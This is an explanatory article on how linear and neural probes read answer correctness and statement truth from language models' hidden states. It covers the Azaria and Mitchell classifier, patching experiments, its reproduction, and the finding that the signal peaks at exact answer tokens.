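# Where language models encode the correctness of their answers: truthfulness signals at answer tokens and their failure to transfer between tasks

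## How a classifier reads correctness from a model's hidden states

Large language models' wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones, so style gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for signs of error in the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A small classifier can often predict from those numbers whether a statement is true, or whether an answer the model has written is correct. The information that allows these predictions is called a truthfulness signal.

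The classifier's predictions tend to be most accurate at the words that state the answer, or just after them, and they often get much worse when the classifier is used on another kind of task. Some researchers take this poor transfer as evidence that a model has several truth signals, each tied to a particular skill, but others disagree.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks a model "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the model responds "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..."

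The model handles this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A comma is usually its own token, and "Hartford" may be one token or two, depending on the model's vocabulary. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

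The hidden state h(l,t) is the vector at layer l and token position t. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A twenty-token response from either model therefore produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. Researchers normally use only one layer and one position. They also differ on where within a layer they take the vector, though this seems to matter little, since Orgad and colleagues compared three places in preliminary experiments and found no significant difference.

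### What a hidden state can and cannot contain

Information moves between token positions through a mechanism called attention. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give, the output of attention at position t is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the earlier ones:

a(t) = Σ α(t,j) · x(j), summed over all j ≤ t

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, and the weight α(t,j) is larger the more similar x(j) is to x(t). The condition j ≤ t matters for probing because it keeps later tokens out of the sum, so a hidden state depends only on the text up to and including its own token. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced this architecture, enforces the condition by setting the similarity score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

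A classifier that reads the hidden state at the last prompt token, the final token before the model starts to answer, cannot distinguish between answers sampled from the same prompt. Suppose the model draws each next token at random in proportion to its probability, and writes "Hartford" on one run and "New Haven" on another. The hidden state at the last prompt token is identical in both runs, so the classifier must give both answers the same score, although one is right and the other wrong. Orgad and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that relied on the last prompt token. The objection applies fully only to sampled answers. In their own main experiments, the model always took its most probable next token, so the prompt determined the response.

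*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that read the hidden state at the last prompt token for 444 programming tasks and predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass. It scored 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A prediction from prompt length alone scored 0.657, so some of the probe's accuracy may only reflect a link between long prompts and hard tasks, but that link doesn't explain most of the margin over chance.

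Because attention runs left to right, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, whether the model wrote that text or somebody else supplied it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, relied on this when they pasted a model's earlier answer into a new prompt and studied the position just after it. A later question also cannot affect an earlier state. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked models to judge their own answers, but took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before the request for a judgement.

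Four positions in the Connecticut example come up again and again in this research:

| Position | In the example | Text that can affect the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question mark, if the prompt is the bare question | The question |
| Exact answer token | "Hartford" | The question and the response up to the city's name |
| Token after the answer | The comma after "Hartford" | The same text and the comma |
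| Last generated token | The token that ends the response, somewhere after "an iconic city" | The question and the whole response |

With chat models, the prompt usually ends in a formatting token instead of a question mark. The exact answer tokens are those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct. Replacing "Hartford" with "Boston" would make the answer wrong, but replacing "iconic" with "historic" would not. When the exact answer spans several tokens, Orgad and colleagues probe the first and last separately.

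Token position matters for detecting errors because a classifier that reads the wrong token may miss information the model has computed elsewhere in the response. It also matters for determining whether a model monitors its own answers, because a signal before the answer can only be a forecast, while a signal at or after the answer could be an evaluation of what the model wrote.

### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input and predicts some property, here correctness. The usual choice is linear:

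p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and adding the constant b gives a total. The sigmoid converts this total into a value between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the answer is correct. A total of 2 gives about 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The vector w is also a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers speak of a truth direction because moving h along w raises the predicted probability, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the probability unchanged.

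The classifier is trained on hidden states from answers already labelled correct or wrong. Logistic regression fits w and b so that p is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Each correct answer adds a penalty of −log p and each wrong one a penalty of −log(1 − p), so a confident mistake is penalised far more than a hesitant one. The language model itself does not change. Orgad and colleagues used a standard software package with its default settings, which also penalise large weights. They trained on 80 per cent of the training data, used the other 20 per cent to choose the layer, and measured performance on separate test data. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing knowledge from training data to model outputs, still uses this recipe. It fits a separate logistic regression at every layer and keeps the layer that does best on a development set.

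Researchers often prefer linear probes, although a larger classifier might score higher. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, discusses an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomly assigned labels that only memorisation could fit. Non-linear probes tended to do well on these labels too. Linear probes showed a larger gap between the real task and the random one, so their success is better evidence about the hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell, however, used a small neural network with three hidden layers.

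Even a linear probe that scores very well establishes only a correlation between hidden states and correctness. The probe and the language model are trained separately, and, as Belinkov points out, the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information to produce its output. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the output changes.

### Where the labels come from

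To label a model's own answers, Orgad and colleagues let the model respond freely to each question and compared its response with the dataset's reference answer. They counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. For example, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." is labeled 1, and the same sentence with "New Haven" in place of "Hartford" is labeled 0. They discarded refusals and checked by hand that the rule was accurate in almost all cases. On one dataset, where the model answers questions with the help of a Wikipedia page, the rule rejected some correct responses, so they used a language model to label the responses instead.

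Labels made this way apply only to the model that gave the answers, because another model would answer some of the questions differently. The probe can also only learn correctness as the marking rule defines it. If the rule rejects good answers because of unusual phrasing, the probe may learn to detect phrasing.

Studies in this field measure either statement truth, which is whether a statement the model reads is true, or answer correctness, which is whether an answer the model generated matches the reference answer. Their results are easy to confuse, but a true statement can be a wrong answer. For example, "Bridgeport is the largest city in Connecticut" is true, but it is the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Connecticut?"

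The larger difference is in the false examples. Azaria and Mitchell, who studied statement truth, made most of theirs by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, producing sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A model might never write that sentence unprompted. In a study of answer correctness, the false examples are the model's own mistakes, which it considered probable enough to generate. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models had more trouble judging their own samples because they tend to rate what they have generated as plausible. So a probe that separates hydrogen's true atomic number from a random one may be relying on how surprising the text is, and that cue is weaker when the errors are the model's own.

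Some designs fall between the two. *LUMOS* pairs each question with one correct answer, which the model may not have written, and one incorrect answer, taken from the model's own generations when they include one. A probe trained on these labels could perform somewhat better by detecting which answers the model would have produced itself.

### Scoring a probe

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6,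 or about 0.83.

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC near 0 means the signal is strong but reversed, with wrong answers scoring above correct ones. When a probe is applied to a new task, an AUC near 0 is therefore a different kind of failure from one near 0.5, which means the probe found no signal.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores in the example were halved, the AUROC would still be 5/6, even though the probe would now give every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. Kadavath and colleagues therefore treat AUROC as a measure of discrimination and separately assess calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A detector used in practice also needs a threshold above which it accepts an answer, and AUROC does not provide one.

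### What the output already reveals

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so it is worth using only if it finds information about correctness that the output probabilities don't already provide. Researchers therefore compare it with an output-confidence baseline, a correctness score computed only from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens.

One such baseline measures confidence by the least probable token in the response. Some versions use the probability itself and others use the logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. But a token can be improbable for reasons unrelated to fact. For example, the model might give "The" a probability of 0.5 at the start of the Connecticut response, because it could equally have begun with "Hartford", and later give "Hartford" a probability of 0.9. The minimum is then 0.5, which reflects a choice of wording.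 Restricting the calculation to the exact answer tokens removes much of this noise. Orgad and colleagues found that this restriction raised the AUROC of the minimum logit from 0.63 to 0.75 on the TriviaQA dataset of trivia questions for Mistral-7b-instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

The other common baseline, P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The experimenter shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability the model gives to "True" as the score. Because the model processes its answer again with an explicit request to assess it, P(True) can detect uncertainty that the original token probabilities did not reflect. But Orgad and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, for Mistral-7b-instruct on Winobias, a test of whether models resolve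 pronouns by grammar or by gender stereotype.

The choice of baseline affects how impressive a probe looks. On arithmetic problems with Llama-3-8b-instruct, another open model, P(True) scored 0.62, while the minimum logit over the exact answer tokens scored 0.89. A probe that scored 0.90 would beat P(True) by 0.28 but the minimum logit by only 0.01.

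## Classifiers trained on true and false statements

Early work on truthfulness signals mostly measured whether statements were true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues did this with a method that needed no labels but required two contrasting versions of every statement. Azaria and Mitchell, who posted the first version of their study in April 2023, wanted a detector that could run while a model was writing.

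### Why a model might track truth

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token. Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model can only do this well if it internally represents whether the last sentence was true, because true and false sentences tend to have different continuations. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" may well call this a past misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to discuss the other planets. If they are right, the hidden states at the end of a statement should contain information about its truth.

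Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model may write a false statement mainly because it picks one token at a time and cannot take any back. For example, "smallest" is a plausible next word after "Pluto is the", since Pluto was once the smallest planet, but there are then few true ways to finish the sentence. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the largest dwarf planets. A true ending was available ("celestial body in the solar system that has ever been classified as a planet"), but it is long and unusual. A model can also give a wrong answer because the right one can be phrased in many ways, which split the probability between them, or because it samples its words at random and happens to draw a wrong one. In all these cases, evidence of the error could appear in the hidden states only after the model had made it.

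Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later turned this argument into a model that they could analyse. They assume that false statements cluster in text, so that one falsehood makes another more likely. Their training examples contain two facts, each a subject followed by an attribute, such as "The capital city of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can predict the second attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the gain per prediction approaches

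H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Even with 99 per cent true examples, a one-layer transformer learned to separate true from false linearly. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

It is less certain that real text has this structure. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that are reported as not having happened, so an article can contain such events without containing a false sentence. Their test on Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, is closer to Azaria and Mitchell's argument. The probability the model gave to the correct ending of a factual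 sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

### The 2023 classifier

Azaria and Mitchell called their method SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They could find no dataset of clearly true or false sentences on unrelated topics, so they built one with 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they filled in templates from tables, using values from the wrong row to make false sentences. For the sixth, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped 48 sentences that either of them questioned.

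The classifier is a neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell did not know which layer would work best. They expected the last layer to focus on predicting the next token and the early layers on low-level features of the text, so they trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, because a classifier tested on a topic from its training data might have learned facts about that topic instead of a general sign of truth. They repeated each run three times from different random starting weights and averaged the accuracy.

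The two models are OPT-6.7b, which Meta released in 2022, and Llama-2-7b, from 2023. The table gives the accuracy for each model's best layer. About half the sentences are true, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Test topic | Sentences | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 | BERT | OPT-6.7b, five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
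| Inventions | 876 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last two columns are baselines. For one, the researchers trained an identical classifier on vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. If wording alone distinguished the false sentences from the true ones, this classifier should have been able to tell them apart, but it did little better than guessing. For the other, the researchers showed OPT-6.7b five labelled statements from the test topic and compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" for a new one. The model did barely better than chance, even though a classifier using its hidden states was 71 per cent accurate.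 Azaria and Mitchell ran the prompting baseline only on OPT-6.7b, so it is unclear how much more accurate the classifier would have been than Llama-2-7b's own judgements.

The researchers suspected that accuracy varied between topics because the models had seen more text about cities and companies than about elements and animals, but they did not test this. The classifier for OPT-6.7b reached 86 per cent on the topics it was trained on, so some of what it learned did not carry over to new topics. When the researchers shuffled the labels, it reached only 62.5 per cent on its own training data, so it could not simply have memorised thousands of sentences.

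Azaria and Mitchell also compared the classifier's scores with the probability that the model gave to each whole sentence. This probability falls with every added word and depends on how common the words are. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people often write the first sentence. The classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62. These examples were hand-picked, and the classifier got another one wrong, giving 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player. Still, the examples make it unlikely that the classifier only tracks sentence probability.

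### Sentences that the model wrote

A detector for a model's errors has to work on text the model itself produces. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b true statements that were not in their dataset and had it write the sentence after each one, always taking the most probable token. After they removed sentences that made no factual claim, 245 remained. Three people checked these against web searches, agreed on almost all of them, and judged 48.6 per cent to be true.

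Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on all six topics of the original dataset and tested it on these sentences. At the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy at the best layer was only 0.64. The AUROC was 0.76 and the classifier labelled about 70 per cent of the sentences true, which suggests that it ranked them fairly well but that the threshold was too low. The researchers therefore used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a better threshold and tested on the rest. The threshold rose to about 0.88 and accuracy to 0.71, compared with 0.57 for BERT with its own adjusted threshold.

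With so few sentences, these figures could easily be off by several percentage points. The labels were also less clear-cut than in the original dataset. For example, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. The best layer was the 28th instead of the 20th, and Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for the change. Still, a classifier trained only on sentences written by others worked partly on the model's own sentences. Setting its threshold required labelled sentences from the new source, so its scores could not serve as probabilities there.

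### Locating the signal at the end of the statement

Azaria and Mitchell read only the final token, though they suggested using the other words in future work. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first investigated where in a sentence the relevant hidden states are. They also wanted to avoid relying on correlation alone, partly because the earlier classifiers had failed on simple variations such as statements containing "not". They used patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes.

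They gave Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family, a prompt with two labelled examples about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The model should continue with "FALSE". A second prompt was identical except that "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The experiment then had three steps:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the hidden state h(l,t) at every layer l and token position t.
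2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same layer and position. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token, and repeat for every layer and position.

Suppose the model gives "FALSE" a probability of 0.9 and "TRUE" 0.1 when no hidden state is replaced. The log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is then about −2.2. If replacing one hidden state changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the difference rises to about 1.4, so that state must contain something that affects the verdict. Replacing a state before the city's name cannot have any effect, because the two prompts and their hidden states are identical up to that point.

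Three groups of hidden states had a large influence. One was over the city's name, where the two prompts differ. Replacing a state there in effect changes the city to Toronto, so Marks and Tegmark took these states to represent the city. Another was at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. When they applied the model's final step directly to these states, the most probable tokens were words such as "true" and "TRUE", so the states already encoded the verdict.

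The middle group was over the statement's last word, "Canada", and the full stop. Both prompts have the same tokens here, so the hidden states can differ only because attention has brought forward information from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark proposed that these states store the statement's truth, because this is the first point at which the model has read the whole claim and the states influence whether the model calls it true.

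The patching result alone does not establish this, because a state that merely recorded "the city was Toronto" for later comparison with "Canada" could produce the same effect. Marks and Tegmark presented their reading as a hypothesis and tested it in the rest of the paper. They fed the model statements without the labelled examples, so that nothing in the prompt called for a judgement about truth, and took the hidden states at the full stop. When they plotted these along the two directions in which they varied most, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Simply copying the city's name would not produce that pattern across many cities. They also shifted the states in the middle group along a direction learned from other statements, which pushed the model's verdicts from false towards true and vice versa.

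Marks and Tegmark mostly used the model's state over the full stop because the state over the last word sometimes reflected which word it was more than whether the statement was true. The full stop is the same token in every statement, and later tokens can read from it through attention. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 gathered information about the statement at the full stop in all the tests, but the 70-billion version did so for statements about cities and not for translations of Spanish words.

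Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, repeated the patching experiment on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaging over many pairs of statements, including 238 about cities. The influential positions were the city's name, the country's name and the last token of the prompt. The country's name is the last word of the statement, so this partly matches Marks and Tegmark's middle group, but Du and colleagues do not list the full stop as influential. They set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing positions, which could have hidden a weaker effect there. Training Llama-3.1-8B to be an assistant barely changed its map of effects, with a correlation of 0.99 between the maps before and after for cities. The end-of-statement signal therefore seems to form before a model learns to answer questions in a chat.

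### The 2025 reproduction

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, set out to reproduce SAPLMA and then test it on more realistic sentences. They trained 20 classifiers per layer on the original dataset and got average accuracies of 0.83 for Llama-2-7b and 0.71 for OPT-6.7b, the same as in 2023. Their results on the 245 generated sentences also closely matched the earlier ones.

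They objected that many of the dataset's false sentences are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", so a classifier might only be detecting strange text. The dataset also includes obscure facts that may not have been in the model's training data, and a classifier cannot recover information the model never learned.

Servedio and colleagues first addressed the strangeness of the false sentences, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. For each true sentence, they generated every false version that the table allowed and computed the model's perplexity on each. They kept a fact only if the true sentence was among the 10 per cent with the lowest perplexity, a rough sign that the model had learned the fact. They then drew the false sentence from versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the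 most plausible. For example, the original dataset gave tantalum the symbol Cs, while the new one gave it Tm. This left about 1,600 sentences per model on five topics, and the false sentences often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

They then tested sentences that the models had written. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA ten times, with examples in the prompt that encouraged it to answer in full sentences, and used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers against the reference answers. They kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, reasoning that it must have learned something about these. One such question produced both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". This left about 5,000 sentences per model, written in answer to questions from 14 quiz websites. They trained the classifier on sentences from 13 of the sites and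 tested it on those from the remaining one.

| Test sentences | Training sentences | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Original, other topics | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Matched for perplexity | Original, other topics | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Matched for perplexity | Matched, other topics | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model's answers to TriviaQA | Answers from other quiz sites | 0.59 | 0.58 |

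Accuracy fell on the matched sentences but stayed well above chance, even for classifiers trained on the original data. Strangeness therefore explains part of the 2023 result but not most of it. Theaccuracy drop varied by topic. When trained on the original data, Llama-2-7b's classifier still scored 0.89 on cities but fell from 0.79 to 0.58 on animals. The 0.58 is imprecise because the animal set had only 116 sentences.

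The classifiers performed much worse on the models' own answers. Adjusting the threshold did not help, and neither did training on the original dataset. On answers to two other sets of questions, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, the classifiers did about as well as guessing. One trained on TriviaQA answers gave a score of 0.79 to the true sentence that Roquefort is made from sheep's milk, and a higher score, 0.85, to the false version with cow's milk.

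Servedio and colleagues conclude that their results partly contradict Azaria and Mitchell's, and suggest that trivia questions involve subtler facts. But their selection of questions also made the task much harder. They left out questions that the model reliably got right or wrong, where a signal should be clearest. Because each remaining question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, a classifier also couldn't improve its accuracy by detecting which questions were difficult. Azaria and Mitchell's 245 sentences were not selected this way, which may be one reason the signal looked stronger there.

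The dataset also kept only the sentences and their labels, although GPT-4o mini had judged whether each sentence answered the question. A true sentence that answered the wrong question would therefore be labeled false, and the classifier would not have the question needed to explain the label.

The choice of token may have mattered too. Servedio and colleagues inspected Azaria and Mitchell's code, found that it took the hidden state from the last token, and did the same. In a template sentence such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", the last word is usually the one that makes the statement true or false, but in freely generated text the answer may appear anywhere. For example, OPT-6.7b wrote "Darth Vader's son is Luke Skywalker, a member of the Rebel Alliance", where the answer ends several words before the token the classifier read.

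## The exact answer token and the peak found there

By October 2024, Orgad and colleagues had tried finding the words that give the answer and reading the hidden state there instead of at the last token. Their paper, published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, compares this position with the last prompt token and the last generated token, which most earlier detectors had used.

### Which tokens count as the answer

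Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. If a model corrects itself, as in "The capital is New Haven. Sorry, it is Hartford", the exact answer is still "New Haven". The marking rule is consistent with this, because it counts a response as wrong when a wrong answer comes first.

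Taken literally, the definition doesn't work well for wrong answers. Replacing the wrong answer "New Haven" with "Boston" leaves it wrong, and only "Hartford" would make it correct. The definition is also too broad, since changing "is" to "isn't" makes a correct answer wrong, although nobody would call "is" the answer. Neither problem affected the experiments, because the researchers used the definition only to check by hand that an automatic method had found sensible words.

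*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the same tokens without mentioning changes in correctness, and its definition applies equally well to right and wrong answers. The definition uses frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes a situation by its participants and their roles and separates the core elements from additional context. In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of South Carolina is "Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education", where "Columbia" is the core element and the rest is context.

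*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar proposal for statements that a model reads. "Boston is in the US" has no truth value until the word "US", so the paper recommends probing there instead of relying on the model to carry the signal to the full stop. In one of its examples, probes trained on last tokens made confident predictions at "the", "city" and "of", before there was any claim to classify.

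Some kinds of answer are harder to handle:

- **Names of several tokens.** At "New" in "New Haven", the hidden state cannot reflect "Haven", and the answer could still become "New London". Only the last token of the name comes after the whole answer.
- **Labels.** When the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative", the exact answer is easy to find. But the hidden state also records which label the model wrote, and that alone can predict correctness. Suppose a model answers "entailment" 100 times and is right 90 times, and answers "neutral" 100 times and is right 50 times. A probe that scored every "entailment" above every "neutral" would reach an AUROC of 0.74 without evaluating any individual answer.
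- **Repeated options.** Winobias includes the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", in which "she" is the developer. A model might respond, "It could be the designer or the developer, but it is the developer." The first profession it mentions is not its answer, and a rule that goes by order would mark the response wrong.
- **Lists.** If the question asks which states border Connecticut, changing any name in "Massachusetts, Rhode Island and New York" makes the answer wrong, so all three are exact answer tokens. There is then no single position where the answer becomes wrong. The datasets in this study ask for one short answer, so its results do not cover lists.

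### How the researchers find them

When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, Orgad and colleagues locate the answer with simple rules. For open questions, they first search the response for the reference answer. If that fails, they give Mistral-7b-instruct the question, the response and worked examples, and ask it to copy only the relevant words or write "NO ANSWER". They check that the copied words occur in the response, and try up to five times. A text search then finds the matching tokens.

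The extracting model has to copy the answer whether or not it is correct. Luo and colleagues use GPT-4o for this step, and their prompt includes a response that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. The right extraction is "Thomas Edison". Another example asks which Swedish actress won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The response wrongly states that none did (Ingrid Bergman won one), and the right extraction is "NO ANSWER".

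Both groups drop responses from which they cannot extract an answer. If they kept these responses, failed extractions might occur mostly in wrong ones, and a probe could score well by detecting the failures. However, the test therefore excludes responses like the one about the Swedish actress, which is wrong but names nobody.

The extraction seems reliable. Orgad and colleagues had each of their four models extract the exact answers from its own responses to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with success rates between 95 and 99 per cent. Luo and colleagues checked GPT-4o's extractions by hand and found 96.62 per cent of them accurate.

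A more serious concern is that, for open questions, a text search finds most of the right answers while a language model finds the wrong ones. If the extracting model tended to copy slightly more than the search would match, such as a full name where the reference has only a surname, the position of the "last" token would differ between the two groups. A probe could then detect this difference instead of correctness.

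Two results suggest that this is not the main source of the signal. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the same rules locate right and wrong answers, and the probe still does best at the exact answer tokens in most cases. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to locate every answer and got similar scores at the last exact answer token. For Llama-3-8B, their AUROC was 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 in the earlier study. They trained on 2,000 examples per dataset, while the earlier study usually used 10,000, which may explain the lower score on TriviaQA.

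### The models and tasks

Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, each in two versions: the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruct model, which further training has taught to follow instructions. They used ten datasets:

| Dataset | Task |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that require combining facts, from memory |
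| HotpotQA with context | Answer the same kind of question with Wikipedia text in the prompt |
| Natural Questions with context | Answer real Google queries with a Wikipedia page in the prompt |
| Movies | Name the actor who played a given character |
| Winobias | Decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to |
| Winogrande | Decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, using common sense |
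| NLI | Decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another |
| Math | Solve arithmetic word problems |
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative |

Most datasets had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Winobias had about 1,500 of each, and Math had about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing.

Many earlier studies put example answers in the prompt so that the model would reply with a single word, which makes the answer easy to find but is unlike ordinary use. In this study, the models wrote freely with little or no instruction, except on IMDB, where the prompt included an example because the models otherwise did not keep to the permitted labels. The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position, using the layer that worked best for that position.

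### The profile along a response

To see where the signal lies, Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every layer and at positions from the end of the question to the end of the response, then plotted the results by layer and token. Probes on the middle and later layers usually scored best.

The scores start high just after the prompt, which Orgad and colleagues suggest reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The scores then fall as the model writes its introductory words, reach their highest point at the exact answer tokens, and drop again before a smaller rise near the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues report this pattern for nearly all their datasets and models.

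Later positions can still use earlier hidden states, so the model has not necessarily lost the information when the scores fall between the question and the answer. At "capital" in "The capital of Connecticut is", the model is mainly predicting "of", so the hidden state there may contain little about whether the answer will be right. The scores come from separate probes, so two high points on the map could involve different directions in hidden-state space.

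The table gives the AUROC at three positions for the two instruct models. Orgad and colleagues call the last prompt token the "end of question".

| Model | Dataset | Last prompt token | Last exact answer token | Last generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
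| Llama-3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The choice of token matters most on Math, where moving from the last generated token to the exact answer gains 0.18 with Mistral-7b-instruct. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8b-instruct, the same move gains only 0.02. Researchers who tested only that model and dataset would have had little reason to look for the exact answer.

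The rise at the end of the response also varies. Probing the last generated token works worse than probing the last prompt token for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, but better for Llama-3-8b-instruct on all three datasets.

The paper's appendix gives results for all four models on all ten datasets, a total of 40 comparisons. In 35 of them, the last exact answer token beats the last prompt token and the last two generated tokens. The margin over the best of these three averages about 0.07 for three of the models, but only 0.03 for the base version of Mistral.

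All five exceptions involve base models. On Movies, the last generated token scores higher than the last exact answer token, by 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama. On NLI, Mistral scores 0.88 at the last prompt token and 0.84 at the answer. The other two are ties with the second-to-last token of the response, for Mistral on IMDB and Llama on NLI. For Mistral on IMDB, the margins of error are also identical. The ties probably occur because the model writes a one-word label and then a token that ends the response, so the label is the second-to-last token and both probes read the same hidden state.

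### The first, last and following tokens

The last exact answer token did better than the first and better than the token just before the answer. The token after the answer did about as well as the last one. Both can draw on the whole answer, unlike the earlier ones. In "Hartford, an iconic city", the comma plays much the same role as the full stop in the statements Marks and Tegmark studied.

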